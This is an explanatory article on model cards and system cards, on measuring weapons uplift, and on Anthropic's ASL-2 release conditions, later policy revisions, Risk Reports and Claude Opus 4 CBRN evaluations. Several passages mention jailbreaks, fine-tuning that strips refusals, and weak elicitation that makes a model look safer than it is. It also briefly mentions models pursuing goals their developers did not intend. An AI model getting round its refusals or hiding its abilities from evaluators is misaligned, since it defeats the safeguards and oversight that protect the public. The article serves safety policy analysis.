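# Model cards and standard release conditions for AI systems at intermediate risk levels

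## What a model card is and what intermediate risk means

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its capabilities, limits, evaluations and intended uses. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models often publish a longer document called a system card, which also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. "Card" on its own refers to either document.

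Researchers first proposed model cards as a remedy for biased image and text classifiers. Since 2023, AI companies have also used them to report whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Sometimes a developer finds early signs of such an ability but judges it too weak to call for strong protections. At this intermediate risk level, the developer publishes the card and applies a short list of standard release conditions, which are the same for every release at that level. These typically include a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring for misuse. Several company policies rely on this combination of card and conditions, as do a California law and a European code of practice in different ways.

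### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, was written for a January 2019 conference on fairness in computing. They worried that models made more errors for some people than for others. Commercial face detectors had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and such faults became known only after the products were in use. The proposed card has nine sections.

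| Section | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, model type, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
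| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise a basic breakdown by group |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, risks and mitigations |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and further advice |

The quantitative analyses are the most useful part of a model card. For a sample card on a smile detector, the researchers split the error rates by age and gender and found that the detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other groups. A second sample card covered a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. The classifier's first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. A company that wants to buy either tool can read the card and judge whether the tool suits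 its customers.

None of the nine sections calls for a test of what a hostile user could do. In the ethical considerations section, the developer should try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. If that isn't possible, the developer can simply note that the risks "were considered but remain unknown." Mitchell and colleagues listed adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, as a separate tool alongside outside audits. This division is sensible for a smile detector, because the model does only one thing and the main danger is that it works badly for some people.

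### From model cards to system cards

Meta began using the term "system card" in 2022. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a document that outlines a system's components, how they interact and how data moves between them. Meta applied the idea to the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). The same image classifier can be used to flag harmful posts or to recommend pleasant ones, so a card for the classifier alone only partly explains how the system affects users.

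OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, applied the format to a general-purpose language model. It covered use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. It also described red teaming (probing a model for dangerous behaviour), which the 2019 template lacked. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for this, in fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. They tested early versions of the model and versions with some protections in place, and the card compares an early version with the one OpenAI launched.

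The red teamers researched a set of questions about weapons using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that could delay or ruin a project, and longer answers contained more errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own to make a weapon, since anyone attempting it would also need materials and laboratory equipment.

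The two names have never had fixed meanings. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published system cards, while Google used model cards plus separate safety documents and Microsoft used "transparency notes". It also found no standard structure, which makes products hard to compare. The length of the cards has changed too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long.

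### Uplift depends on the baseline

The red teamers' comparison of GPT-4 with a search engine was an informal measurement of uplift: the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, compared with what they could do without it. As a formula,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline),

where the baseline is whatever tools and information the person is assumed to have already.

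This example uses invented numbers and a harmless task. A hundred students try to write a correct procedure for growing a common bacterium. 10 succeed with textbooks alone, 30 with a search engine, 55 with last year's chatbot and 60 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 50 percentage points over textbooks, 30 over the search engine and 5 over the older chatbot. All three figures are correct, and a developer could honestly publish any of them.

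Companies have chosen different baselines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares their wording. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Amazon's is publicly available research and tools such as internet search. Anthropic used a demanding baseline in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which describes significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else.

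*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues for judging openly released models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to existing technologies and to models that are already available. This baseline moves with the technology. If people can already get a dangerous answer from a free model, withholding one more source of it protects few of them. But small increases add up. Ten successive releases could each add five points over the one before and each look harmless, while the total reaches fifty. A baseline fixed at 2021 captures that accumulation, though it shows little about how much any single release matters. Many tests use neither baseline, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

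Even a well-chosen baseline is hard to reproduce in an experiment. Anthropic has limited comparison groups to "2023 level online resources". But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home.

A model can also give excellent answers and still provide little uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with at most limited training in the relevant science to plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group had only public tools, one had the model from the start, and one planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings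 equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They argue that before a study begins, testers should define the type of actor, the baseline, the scope of the attack and what counts as a material effect.

Two trials from February 2026 also show how much the task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. The novices were about four times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. This is one reason *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to report scores in system cards for the human alone, the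 AI alone and the two together.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). However, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and the trial was too small to exclude a real benefit. A later analysis estimated that novices with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both trials used an internet-only baseline and models from 2025. Their results probably differ mainly because one tested answering questions and the other tested handling cells, and neither result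 can be assumed to hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Capability thresholds and the band below them

METR compared twelve frontier safety policies, which are published protocols for how a company will test its most advanced models for severe risks and respond to what it finds. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. To set one, a company starts from a plausible route to catastrophe, such as a small group making a biological weapon, and works out what help the group would need from a model. The ability to give that help becomes the threshold, and the company tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must apply stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's policy current in December 2025 set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate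 science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A model at the intermediate risk level shows early signs of the dangerous ability, but its developer judges it to be just below the threshold. Microsoft's policy explicitly includes such a level, called "medium". A model rated "low" gives no answer on CBRN attacks, or only public information. A "medium" model gives some help to someone who already has a doctorate-level education in the field and wants to develop a known threat. A "high" model gives meaningful help to a person with an ordinary science education, or helps an expert work towards a new threat. OpenAI's early tiers also had a medium level, and in 2024 the company placed its o1-preview model there because it could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats. Anthropic's 2023 policy had no separate middle level and left such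 models under its baseline measures, called ASL-2.

A model can know a lot and still raise the risk only a little, partly because its answers add little to what a search engine returns and partly because it is unreliable. Unreliability matters more for a weapon than for an essay because building a weapon requires many steps to go right in a row. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and a novice with a model gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. It rises to 35% at 90% per step and to 60% at 95%. Real projects allow retries and their steps are not independent, so these figures are only a rough illustration. They suggest that a fairly modest improvement can move a model out of the intermediate band, and that partial progress of the kind Hong and colleagues saw deserves attention even when hardly anyone finishes.

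Placing a model in the band is a judgement, and developers now acknowledge this. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Anthropic's best model, the company described the uplift for would-be weapon makers as limited but said it was uncertain. A model can also cross one risk threshold but not the next. In a September 2026 card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

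The most capable models are now above the intermediate level in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three new models, even the cheapest, as above the company's "High" threshold in both fields, though all three remain below it for AI self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. In biology and cybersecurity, the intermediate level now applies mostly to smaller, older or less capable models.

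### Describing, deciding and limiting

A single model card often reports three activities that are easily confused: describing a model, deciding whether to release it, and limiting what users can do with it. A description informs readers, while a release decision requires someone with the authority to block the release. Limits on use, such as refusals, automatic filters, account bans and restricted access, directly affect users.

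Mitchell and colleagues separated describing a model from deciding whether to release it. They intended a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. Company policies similarly separate limits on a model's use from decisions about deployment. METR found measures against misuse in all twelve policies, but conditions for halting a deployment in only nine.

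Recent releases show how far the three can diverge. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Another company could have read the same test results and decided otherwise. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations under one card. Fable 5, for general use, blocks work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant blocks lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Because the underlying model is the same, what a stranger can do with it depends on the blocks and the access list.

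The confusion is understandable because the 2019 card did limit use in one respect. It listed out-of-scope uses, an idea inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and the sample card for the smile detector warned against using it to read emotions. Such warnings work on readers who want to avoid doing harm, but someone planning an attack has no reason to obey them and may even learn from the card. Meta acknowledged that too much detail could help malicious actors.

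A card can therefore reduce deliberate misuse only if other people act on it. A regulator, an outside researcher or a customer might spot a weak test and press the developer to delay a release or tighten its safeguards. The card has to appear early enough for them to act, contain enough detail to check, and be truthful. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. These conditions matter most at the intermediate level, where the developer has already judged the strongest safeguards unnecessary and more depends on the card. Companies and lawmakers have to decide whether a good description of such a model can replace a real decision about releasing it and real limits on its use.

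## Anthropic's ASL-2 standard: a model card among other release conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. The versions from 2023 to 2025 are the clearest written example of a policy that requires a model card and a fixed list of other release conditions. In 2026 Anthropic dropped the list and began publishing periodic reports on the risks of all its models.

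### What counted as ASL-2

In version 1.0 of the policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The levels cover only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, obviously poses no such risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

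ASL-2 lies between these levels. It covers models that "do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe" but show early signs of the abilities that a catastrophe would require. A model fits the definition if its information on catastrophic misuse adds little to what a search engine provides, or if it gives information that a search engine couldn't find, but too unreliably to raise the risk of real harm by much. The policy's example of the second case is unreliable information about bioweapons. Anthropic estimated that Claude 2, its main model at the time, generally added little to a search engine on such topics and sometimes gave information that was harder to find, but unreliably.

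A model's unreliability offers little reassurance, because a user with some training can discard wrong answers, and better prompts or tools can make the model more consistent. Anthropic promised to keep testing its models for signs of ASL-3 abilities because it saw a real risk that the next generation would reach that level.

Anthropic specified in a footnote that it measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, which is stricter than the marginal-risk approach. A model could move down from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because a rival's chatbot was equally dangerous. The company wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each developer points to the others to justify its own risks.

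### The release conditions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set five conditions for deploying an ASL-2 model. Version 2.2 (2025) restated them in an appendix with a few changes.

| Condition | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Change in version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A published card for each significant new model, covering capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses | None |
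| Acceptable use policy | Enforced rules that forbid, at a minimum, catastrophic and high-harm uses | None |
| Vulnerability reporting | Clear ways for consumers and software developers to report harmful outputs | Adds a bug bounty |
| Refusal training | Training the model to refuse requests for help in causing harm | None |
| Trust and safety tooling | Automated detection of harmful prompts and answers, with enforcement, and filtering of customers' training data | Moves the protections for customers' training into a separate entry |

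Besides the model card, the standard includes refusal training, which changes what the model will do. The detection tooling included a classifier, a separate model that flags harmful prompts and answers. It can catch requests that the main model should have refused. The use policy gives Anthropic grounds to restrict a customer's access, and the reporting channel brings in cases that the automated measures missed.

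Anthropic did not expect these measures to stop a determined weapon maker. Version 1.0 presents them as a response to "trust and safety, legal, and ethical risks", because the company held that ASL-2 models carried no significant risk of catastrophe. The 2025 version describes their purpose as reducing the prevalence of misuse. The case for safety at ASL-2 therefore depended mainly on the finding that the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, and the conditions offered only modest protection if that finding was wrong.

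None of the five conditions sets a minimum level of performance. Anthropic did not specify what share of harmful requests a model must refuse or how many the classifier must detect, so a model whose refusals a skilled user could easily get around would still meet the standard. By contrast, ASL-3 under version 2.2 required testers to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from the deployed system.

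Two of the measures in version 2.2 address known ways around a model's refusals. The first covers fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data), which Anthropic acknowledged probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove. When customers fine-tune a model through Anthropic's products, the company filters their data for harmful material and automatically checks that the model still refuses what it should. Version 1.0 already included this protection in a sentence about tooling. The second measure, a bug bounty, was new to the list. Through it, Anthropic pays people who find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's refusals across many topics.

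Anthropic also needed to protect the model from theft, because someone who steals its weights, the trained parameters that make it work, can run it without a classifier or the risk of an account ban. The ASL-2 security standard in version 2.2 calls for a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". It covers suppliers, offices, staff, the separation of internal systems, infrastructure and daily operations. Specific measures include visitor logs, security keys for sensitive work, access based on a person's job, and strict rules for copying weights. A well-organised criminal group might still get through, and ASL-3 security is meant to resist most such groups. In 2024 Anthropic removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers, reasoning that these models had not yet reached a harmful level of ability.

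### How a model stayed at ASL-2

Since version 2.0, from October 2024, "ASL-2" has referred to the set of measures, not the model. A new model could keep the ASL-2 measures only if Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below every capability threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply ASL-3. This put the burden of proof on the developer, at least on paper.

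The process began with a preliminary assessment, which compared the new model with the last one to be fully tested. A comprehensive assessment followed if effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order one. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

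Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in the algorithms. Anthropic judged it by performance. If an older model would have needed four times its training computation to do as well as the new one, effective compute had risen fourfold. Suppose a new model uses twice the computation of the old one, and better algorithms make each unit of computation worth 1.5 times as much. Effective compute has tripled, so this trigger doesn't apply. If better algorithms had instead doubled the value of each unit, effective compute would have risen fourfold and the trigger would apply.

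Each new model was compared with the last fully tested one, so Anthropic could not avoid testing by increasing effective compute in small steps. Two successive releases that each doubled it would together reach the fourfold limit. In the same document, Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms had contributed a further 2.8-fold, or nearly twelvefold in all. At that pace, effective compute rises fourfold in about seven months, so the two triggers roughly matched.

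In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to make four showings:

1. **Threat models.** The company had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious combinations of attacker, method and harm, and that it had left no substantial risk untested.
2. **Evaluations.** Its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers also had to check that a poor score reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test.
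3. **Elicitation.** Researchers had to try to bring out the model's full ability, with the resources that a realistic attacker would have, and still fail to get sufficiently useful results. They tested versions without refusal training, since an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model.
4. **Forecasting.** The company had to make an informal forecast of how far further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

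The third showing is especially easy to get wrong, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests under version 1.0 had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps or keeping the best of several answers. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but they show that even the developer that wrote the rules had trouble following them exactly.

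Staff then compiled the results in a Capability Report, in which they argued that the model was far enough below the threshold and made recommendations about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and made the final decision. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training until ASL-3 measures were ready. Before going ahead, the two officials had to share their decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic would usually seek expert feedback to improve its future methods, but in high-stakes cases it would probably seek it before deciding.

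Anthropic promised to publish a summary of the Capability Report, with sensitive details removed, when it deployed the model. The model card also came at this stage, after the chief executive and the officer had made their decision. Anthropic had to publish a card for a significant new model, so the card was a condition of release, but it only reported that decision. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out a threshold for automating AI research was becoming hard and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Readers could learn about this doubt and criticise the decision, but they had no formal part in making it.

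Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 measures in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

### Risk Reports and the end of the list

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on.

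Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Each report describes how the models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work. It also estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described. If Anthropic defends a decision mainly by arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

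In some respects this requires more than the old model card did, since the 2023 card had to describe a model's capabilities and evaluations but not defend the decision to release it. The weakness is that a Risk Report doesn't come with each release, so Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, in a system card or elsewhere, when it deploys a significantly more capable model. A cheaper model that is weaker than the company's best may need no analysis of its own, and most models at the intermediate level are now of this kind.

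Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Whether a model is "highly capable" depends on whether AI is automating AI research, so a model's ability to help make a biological weapon does not trigger a review on its own.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

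- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2, also in April, let the Trust request an outside review and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4, in July, revised the research threshold again and required Anthropic to disclose that it had made redactions. It also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see a fully unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

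Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the ASL-2 conditions. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it still uses ASLs to describe the protections on its existing models. For future models, it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. The policy's table of safeguards now begins with models that can significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it has no row for models below that level.

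Dropping the list probably changed little in Anthropic's daily work. The company still publishes system cards and enforces a usage policy, and California's SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also ran bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. But the list was useful to outsiders, who could check whether Anthropic had met the conditions for a less dangerous model. Version 3.4 of the policy makes no general promise to publish a card for each significant model.

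### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

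Under version 2.2, this kind of doubt led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Doubt was more damaging to this aim, because a developer that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case to make to others. US federal policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the demands of the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

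Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its influence. This argument is serious for the most powerful models but much weaker for the ASL-2 conditions, which were easy enough for one company to apply without anyone else's cooperation.

Critics objected that the new policy was weaker. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3 promises a delay only in particular circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong protections. The Roadmap's goals are explicitly not hard commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.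 It valued the new reports but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep.

An Anthropic employee had expected this objection and answered it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day version 3.0 came out. The employee argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. A footnote to version 2.2 supports this defence. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for government regulation. The old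 commitment was therefore less firm than it looked, but the new one is still weaker because the exception in the footnote has become the general approach.

Anthropic can still choose to hold models back. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

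### Outside checks on the Risk Reports

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports, so their value depends partly on whether anyone can check them. METR, which introduced the general framework that the policy follows, has reviewed parts of both reports from 2026. In the February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

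The second report, from August, contains a clearer example of a self-written document giving the wrong impression. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

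In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models covered in August posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and two is small, and the public sentence may have been literally true. But it left out Anthropic's own doubt, and a doubling would have changed how readers saw the result.

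The policy makes this problem worse. Its threshold for automated AI research also involves a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and crossing that threshold is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so a developer that underestimates the acceleration could also conclude that it needs no outside reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

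METR's access had limits too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review of the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

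The August report also disclosed a failure closer to the old ASL-2 conditions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". It deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but a card or report written before it noticed the gap could not have warned anyone. Finding such a gap sooner would take regular tests of the classifiers.

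## Claude Opus 4 and the measurement of uplift near a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a single system card. Opus 4, the stronger of the two, became the first model to carry the ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4 kept the ASL-2 conditions, as every earlier Claude model had. The test results behind both decisions, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), show how a developer can come to doubt its baseline conditions without proof that its model is dangerous.

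### The CBRN-3 threshold

The decision depended on a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic defined this as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training, alone or in groups, obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Testers compare what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model to what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. They assume the attacker has funding and up to a year, but starts without specialist expertise.

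The definition does not quantify "significant". Anthropic admitted in footnotes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a more precise list of worrying abilities, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The public therefore could not check a model against the list.

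The published evidence is also narrower than the threshold, because almost all of it concerns biology, where Anthropic expected the largest harms. The company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level findings with Anthropic, which does not publish them.

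### The planning trial

Anthropic measured uplift by giving groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to write start-to-finish plans for how someone might acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

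| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 under the same updated grading.

For this trial, Anthropic treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that cut-off to rule out CBRN-3.

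The error ranges support that caution. With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within Opus 4's range of 50% to 76%. The uncertainty about the control group matters even more. If its true average were 38%, the top of its range, Opus 4's ratio would be about 1.7. If it were 12%, the ratio would be 5.25, which is above the upper cut-off. Groups of ten people are too small to tell these cases apart, or to clear Sonnet 4, whose ratio would be 3.5 if the control average were 12%. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

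A more basic problem is that no model could have reached the upper cut-off, because the control group scored 25% and five times that is 125%. Anthropic's alternative cut-off was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gap between the two scores, it was also unreachable, since the gap could be at most 0.75. The trial could fail to show that a model was safely below the threshold, but it could hardly have shown that a model had crossed it.

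### The other biological tests

Anthropic separates tests that rule an ability out from tests that rule it in. If a model fails a task that any dangerous model could do, it probably lacks the ability. Showing that a model has the ability takes harder tasks and consistent success, and usually a trial with human participants. Most of the tests for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could only rule abilities out. Anthropic ran them on several versions from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and compiled all the scores in the report for its decision-makers. The table shows the tests for CBRN-3 other than the planning trial.

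| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended questioning by biosecurity experts | Expert judgement | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
| Two long virology tasks, done with software tools | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
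| 33 questions on biological weapons | Beats or matches experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Avoiding the safety checks of DNA suppliers | A complete, workable design | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

Opus 4 passed the upper cut-off on one of the virology tasks. Sonnet 4 scored between the cut-offs on both, a range where Anthropic's rule calls for further evaluation. The virology questions with images no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones, because Sonnet 3.7 had already scored higher than the experts. The weapons questions gave one of the most reassuring results, but Anthropic considered that test unreliable because scores varied so much between human graders.

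Results can also depend heavily on how testers count repeated attempts. Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of questions about unusual but harmless biological engineering, but its score rose to 81% when Anthropic kept only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. The virology tasks allowed the model five attempts, so by the same reasoning those scores may overstate what an attacker would get, which is the safer error when the aim is to rule out an ability.

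### Acting on what the tests could not rule out

Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, though it never concluded that the model had. Version 2.2 of its policy put the burden of proof on the developer, so once Anthropic failed to make its case for ASL-2, it had to apply the same protections as if the model had crossed the threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic correctly described the decision as a precaution and reserved the right to relax the protections if later tests were more reassuring.

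A good argument for this rule is that unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones could. Protecting a model that doesn't need it blocks some scientists' legitimate questions and adds to the company's computing costs, but leaving a dangerous model unprotected may contribute to an attack that nobody can undo. The rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because those with weak evidence have to accept stricter safeguards.

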